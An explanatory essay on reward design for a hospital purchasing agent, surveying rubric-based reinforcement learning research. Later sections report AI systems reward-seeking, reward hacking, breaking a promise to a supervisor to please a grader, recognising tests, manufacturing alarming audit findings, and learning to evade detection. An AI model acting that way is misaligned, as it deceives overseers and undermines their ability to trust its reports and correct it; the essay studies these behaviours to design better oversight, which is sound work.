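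Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, explain how one common method, group relative policy optimisation, uses such numbers. The model produces several answers to the same task, a grader gives each a reward r, and the method converts the rewards into

(r − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes answers more likely when their result is positive and less likely when it is negative. With the plain average as the reward, plan A gets +1.07, plan B −1.34 and plan C +0.27, so the agent learns to propose more plans like A, slightly more like C and fewer like B. Other weights can put C ahead of A, but no weighted sum makes B the best plan.

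The overseer's choices reveal something about her weights. If she prefers C to A, and savings and reliability count equally with her, she must give worker safety at least 36% of the weight. If she picks B, she isn't using a weighted sum. A developer could estimate her formula from a few hundred decisions, as Goldberg did for his clinical psychologists, and show it to her before training on it, in case she has been giving worker safety less weight than she thought.

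### The dispute over a single reward

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising a reward could be enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs to see nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter. The proposal is close to the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts that hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

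Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). They objected to the assumption that the reward is a single number, not to maximising reward. They argued that one number can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals and machines, and that even where it worked, building powerful systems around it would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. They preferred agents that receive a separate reward for each objective.

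The two sides disagree less about plan B than they might seem to, because a single number can represent any fixed ranking of finished plans. The hospital could award 3 points for B, 2 for C and 1 for A, and the agent would learn to propose B. A weighted sum rules B out, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum.

Separate rewards have a clearer advantage when priorities change. Suppose a factory fire persuades the hospital to double the weight on worker safety. An agent that learned only from totals would need new training, because it never learned which part of each total came from safety. An agent that learned to predict the three results separately could apply the new weights immediately. But training this second agent would probably cost more, and somebody would still have to choose the weights before the agent could act.

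Using a single reward also requires deciding whether to score each contract separately or average the ratings over a year. Suppose the hospital signs two contracts a year and bases the agent's reward on the lowest rating. If it scores each contract separately, the agent does best with plan B, whose lowest rating is 5. If it averages the year's ratings first, the agent does better with one contract like A and one like C, whose lowest average is 5.5. The agent would then satisfy a rule meant to encourage balance by signing two very unbalanced contracts. Averaging may be fine for a budget, since money saved on one contract can pay for another, but the workers in plan A's factory gain nothing from the safety of plan C's.

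### Rewards that can favour plan B

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, describe a family of formulas that runs from the ordinary average to the lowest rating. For three ratings a, b and c, it is

M = ((aᵖ + bᵖ + cᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this formula gives the plain average. As p falls, low ratings count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest rating as p goes to minus infinity. The table shows the results for the three plans and also includes a reward with a hard limit.

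| Reward | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (p = 1) | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 | A |
| p = 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | C |
| Geometric mean (p near 0) | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 | B |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Average, or 0 if any rating is below 4 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | B |

Changing p alone, with the weights fixed, can make any of the three plans win. The choice of p is therefore as much a value judgement as the choice of weights, and it is harder to discuss. A head of procurement can say what a safer factory is worth to her in dollars, but she probably has no view on whether p should be 0.5, which makes C win, or 0.25, which makes B win.

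Rewards that protect the weakest dimension can also be hard to learn from. If an agent starts out proposing only plans like A, a hard limit gives them all a 0. No plan scores above the group's average, so the agent learns nothing, even if some of the factories are slightly safer than others. Using the lowest rating as the reward avoids this problem because it rises with every small improvement in safety. But while safety is the weakest dimension, savings and reliability don't raise the reward, so an agent could waste a million dollars without losing any reward.

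A softer version of the limit uses a weight that moves. The agent's reward might be

savings + λ × (worker safety − 4)

where training raises λ while average worker safety is below 4 and lowers it when safety is above 4. The overseer chooses the limit, which she can understand, and training finds the weight. Josef Dai and colleagues used this approach in *Safe RLHF* (2024) to make a chatbot helpful while limiting harmful answers. The limit applies to an average, however, so an agent that alternated between plans A and C would meet it comfortably with an average safety rating of 5.5.

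Developers can also avoid combining the measures into a total by training on one dimension at a time, such as savings in the first week and worker safety in the second. While the agent trains on savings, nothing in the reward stops it from becoming careless about safety, so its final behavior may depend on which dimension comes last.

### Written weights against an overall judgement

Researchers have compared several of these rewards by training language models with rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria for grading an output. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the weighted sum as the basic rubric reward. Only four of the 19 methods it lists are for agents. The five experiments below all trained or tested models on written answers and conversations, and other AI models did most of the grading. None let an agent buy anything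 or measured what happened to anyone afterwards.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a grader should follow written weights. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. One version of the reward checked each criterion separately and added up the weights of those the answer met: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10.

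The overall rating produced the best models. They did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a medical test, than models trained with a grader that rated answers without a rubric, and up to 7% better on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues found the written weights easier to interpret but "brittle". Under those weights, meeting two important criteria (1.4 in total) also more than made up for missing an essential one (1.0).

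This seems to conflict with the finding that formulas usually beat experts who combine the same information in their heads. But the weights in this formula were guesses, and the grader may have taken into account that missing one essential fact made the rest of an answer useless, which a sum can't express. An AI grader also doesn't get tired or distracted as people do. The same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards and graded the medical test, so some of the 31% could come from learning what that grader scores highly. The science test had correct answers, so it doesn't have this problem.

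The content of the rubric mattered too. Models trained with one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than models trained with a list written for each question. In a smaller medical experiment that used the overall rating for training, models scored 35.9% when their rubrics were written with a reference answer and 32.0% when they were written without one. Models trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. For the purchasing agent, choosing criteria that fit the contract may therefore matter as much as deciding how to add them up. For example, the factory's chemical safety would be a criterion for a glove contract but not for a software contract.

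Training on overall ratings may produce a better agent and still make it harder to hold anybody responsible. If the agent later neglects worker safety, the hospital can check whether a written weight for safety was too low, but it has no way to look up how much safety counted in ten thousand overall ratings.

### Rewarding the weakest criterion

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on hard rules or the lowest score with rewards that simply add up the scores. They trained three models with each kind of reward, using 10,000 general and 10,000 science examples, and tested them on six benchmarks covering writing, emotional intelligence, science and health. The table shows average scores out of 100.

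| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Hard rules that can veto an answer | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
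| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The two rewards that protect the weakest criterion did worse than the sums at every size. On one benchmark, AlpacaEval, they left the largest model worse than before training. The hospital may still be right to keep its floor on worker safety, because the benchmarks mostly measure overall quality, and an overseer who sets a floor has already accepted a lower average in return for avoiding something terrible. A fairer test would count how often each model produced an answer with a disastrous weakness.

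Huang and colleagues' own method, Focal Reward, keeps the sum but shifts weight during training towards criteria that the model's better answers still fail. It multiplies each weight by roughly

(1 − P)²

where P is how fully those answers already satisfy the criterion, from 0 to 1. If P is 0.9 for savings and 0.4 for worker safety, the factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so safety counts 36 times as much as savings if the two started equal. The better of the method's two versions beat the best fixed reward in all 18 comparisons of a model on a benchmark. It also raised scores on the criteria that the models had found hardest.

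The method assumes that a criterion with more room for improvement deserves more effort. That makes sense for an essay, but a purchasing agent's safety ratings might stay low because its suppliers keep no records, and more effort wouldn't change that. Because the weights change, nobody can say in advance how many dollars the agent will give up for a point of safety, either.

Tu and colleagues tested selecting conversational replies by their lowest score. For each turn, a model wrote eight replies, and an AI judge gave each one a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for warmth. The replies were ranked by the lower of their two scores, and the model was trained to prefer the top reply to the bottom one. On 406 turns of emotional support, the lower score averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained to imitate human supporters. In price negotiations, it averaged 0.66, compared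 with 0.58 for a model that had no such training.

These gains don't show that the lowest score is a better reward than the sum, because Tu and colleagues didn't train a model on pairs ranked by the sum. They also used the same judge to choose the training examples and score the results. Over ten-turn conversations with a simulated person, the new model stayed well ahead of the imitator, but it averaged 0.29 against 0.32 for the original model, which had neither kind of training. In the negotiations, its lead had disappeared by the eighth turn. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method corrects an existing imbalance but otherwise does little. An overseer could check whether her agent's plans are lopsided before deciding that she needs the method.

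### One group of criteria at a time

Lan and colleagues sorted the doctors' criteria in HealthBench into five groups, such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and trained on one group at a time instead of on a total across all the criteria. They trained models of four sizes on 4,000 examples and tested them on 1,000 others. The new method beat the ordinary weighted sum at every size, by between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model scored 0.788 with the new method and 0.762 with the weighted sum.

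One explanation for why the sum does worse is that averaging hides differences between answers. When a model wrote 16 answers to each question, the variance of the total reward was 0.10, while the variance within single groups was 0.16 to 0.20. This explanation seems incomplete, because the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences equally has no effect. Averaging does harm only if it shrinks real differences in quality more than it shrinks the grader's errors.

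The order of the groups affected the results, as one would expect if later training partly undoes earlier training. Lan and colleagues added a search for a good order. Their method still uses weights inside each group. If the hospital put injuries, wages and fire exits in one "workers" group, good wages could still make up for a locked exit.

### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Weights have their intended effect only if the grader can tell good from bad equally well on every criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. Suppose a grader gives cheap factory plans 0.95 for price and expensive ones 0.05, but gives safe plans only 0.6 for safety and dangerous ones 0.4. The gains are 0.9 and 0.2, so even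 if the designer weights the two criteria equally, a low price counts 4.5 times as much as safety.

Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores to equalise the gains, using the correct answers for each criterion. An AI judge, Mistral-7B, scored sets of answers, and the researchers counted how often the total put a whole set in the right order. Rescaling reduced this from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling magnifies the judge's errors along with its judgements. To turn the safety gain of 0.2 into 1, the hospital would have to multiply every safety score by 5, so an error of 0.2 would become an error of 1 and could cancel the whole effect of a safe factory.

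The imbalance does harm when the worse answer meets the criteria with large gains. The judge ordered 99% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore cap extreme scores instead of equalising them, so that no single criterion can dominate. Capping raised the share of correctly ordered sets from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first dataset. Training a model on the raw sums raised its score on a writing test from 43.3 to 45.8, while training it on the capped sums raised the score to 52.2.

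Using a better judge helped more than weighting the criteria. Replacing Mistral-7B with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of correct orderings from 75.3% to 84.9% with no change in how the scores were added up. Weighting each criterion by its official importance lowered accuracy in four of ten tests and made no difference in two. The hospital should probably pay for better evidence about factories before it adjusts the weight for worker safety. However, Fan and colleagues defined the best answer as the one that met the most criteria, so their test can't detect when one error matters more than all the others.

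### Agents that aim at the grader

All these rewards rely on the agent learning to do what the grader is trying to reward. It might instead learn to work out what the grader will reward, and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because an agent that cares about worker safety and one that cares about approval act identically as long as the grader rewards worker safety.

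To test whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed each of them preferred. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on the first set should keep the promise if it follows the leadership and break it if it follows the grader.

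The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

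The later model could look more honest than the earlier one or far less honest, depending on what it believed about the grader. The same trend appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding tests in which the grader and the users or developers supposedly preferred different programming styles. The model's preferences changed much less over training when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader. In a separate model that had learned to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

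*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. An agent that inflates a safety rating because it expects no audit is doing both, while one that reports the true rating only because it expects an audit is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. The overseer will be happy with the second agent until it handles a contract that it knows nobody will audit, because it then has no reason to report the true rating.

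More training may not remove the tendency. Developers usually correct an unwanted behaviour by adding training cases where it leads to a low reward. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward in those cases too, so the added training doesn't penalise the tendency.

It is uncertain how widely this result applies. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Reward-seeking may need a more capable model or more training than Olmo 3 had, but nobody has established that. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released product would have.

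### Why training spreads some habits

The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training could be part of the explanation. A habit such as checking shipping costs earns reward only in purchasing tasks, but a habit of asking what the grader wants can earn reward in every task. The more varied the tasks, the more often training reinforces the general habit, so that habit can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. This is a toy model, and the paper presents the link with variety as a hypothesis.

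Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want developers to find and remove the pressure that favours a bad trait, instead of arguing about that pressure in general terms or punishing the trait after it appears.

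A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which the reward depends only on an action's quality, but an unrelated trait tends to accompany good actions. Suppose half of an agent's plans are good, and 70% of the good plans and 40% of the poor ones omit the name of the factory. If the head of procurement approves exactly the good plans, 70% of the approved plans omit the name, compared with 55% of all plans. Training on her approvals therefore teaches the agent to omit the name more often, although she never wanted that. A dashboard with a row for the factory's name would let her notice the habit, but a reward based on her approvals would still spread it.

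Good habits can spread in the same way. OpenAI added a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for people's welfare, to a model's broader training. The model became more truthful and open to correction, and it also improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and reward-hacking. So an agent that learns from several measures won't necessarily treat each one as just a requirement to get past, and the kind of examples that accompany the purchasing tasks may matter.

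### Approval of a report as the reward

If the hospital uses the head of procurement's approvals as the reward, training rewards the agent for writing more persuasive reports just as it does for finding better suppliers. A dashboard gives her more to check than a single score does, but it doesn't remove this problem.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They first rewarded it with a score for how concerning its findings were, and then with a yes or no for models in which they had hidden a known fault. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A purchasing agent could learn to manufacture good news in the same way, since good news gets its plans approved.

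Comparing two investigations of the same hidden fault worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no hidden fault, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding them and 72.7 for audit quality. A stronger model without this training scored 68.0 for audit quality. The hospital could copy this by having two versions of its agent report on the same factory, using some factories its inspectors already know to be dangerous and some they know to be safe. The grader could then reward the more accurate report instead of the more attractive plan.

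Better checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if an agent still gains reward by breaking a rule after the expected penalty is subtracted, further training can make it better at escaping detection. It may be safest to use the head of procurement's approvals only to decide which contracts the hospital signs, and to base training on invoices, delivery records and factory audits.

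### Measures kept out of training

The hospital could also show overseers some measures that training never uses. Suppose the reward includes inspectors' ratings of worker safety, and workers can make complaints through a separate telephone line. If the ratings rise from 5 to 8 over a year and complaints fall, the factories have probably become safer. If the ratings rise but complaints stay the same, the agent may have learned to pick factories that are good at passing inspections. Overseers can use the complaints as a check only because the agent was never rewarded for reducing them.

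The hospital should hold back one measure of worker safety from the reward, not all of them. An agent with no reward for safety has no reason to spend any of its searches on it, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. The problem would be worse with a reward-seeking agent, which might neglect anything it believed the grader ignored.

A measure can also enter training by accident. If the head of procurement reads the complaints before she approves a contract, and her approvals serve as the reward, the complaints can influence what the agent learns. The simplest solution is to have somebody else read the complaints, such as the ethics committee. If she has to see them, she could record her rating for training before she reads them.

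A more serious objection is that overseers will use the held-back measure to choose between agents, which makes it a target even though no agent trained on it. If the hospital tries eight agents and keeps the one with the fewest complaints, it favours agents that keep complaints low, including any that do so by choosing factories where workers are afraid to call.

This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. Choosing one of eight agents conveys at most three bits of information, since three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. Training on ten thousand approvals can convey up to ten thousand bits, and so can shape the agent's behaviour in far more detail. Selection may favour an agent that happens to look good on complaints, but it can't train the agent step by step to look good.

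The protection weakens if developers keep trying until something passes. Suppose their training method always produces agents that neglect workers, and each of these agents has a 10% chance of looking fine on complaints. The chance that at least one of seven passes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

If the developers discard the failures and keep the first agent that passes, they will probably have a bad agent with a good result after seven attempts. They would do better to find out why an agent failed, change the training method, and tell the hospital how many versions they tried. Machine learning researchers often keep one set of examples for choosing between models and another for a final test. The hospital could likewise choose between agents by complaints, then check the winner once against unused injury records.

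The final measure should, where possible, come from the agent's effects rather than from a test it can recognise. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that identified an experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. An agent can't improve injury records by guessing what the evaluator wants, because the records depend on the factory it chose. But serious injuries are rare and the records arrive late, so the hospital may have to rely on quicker measures for the first year or two.
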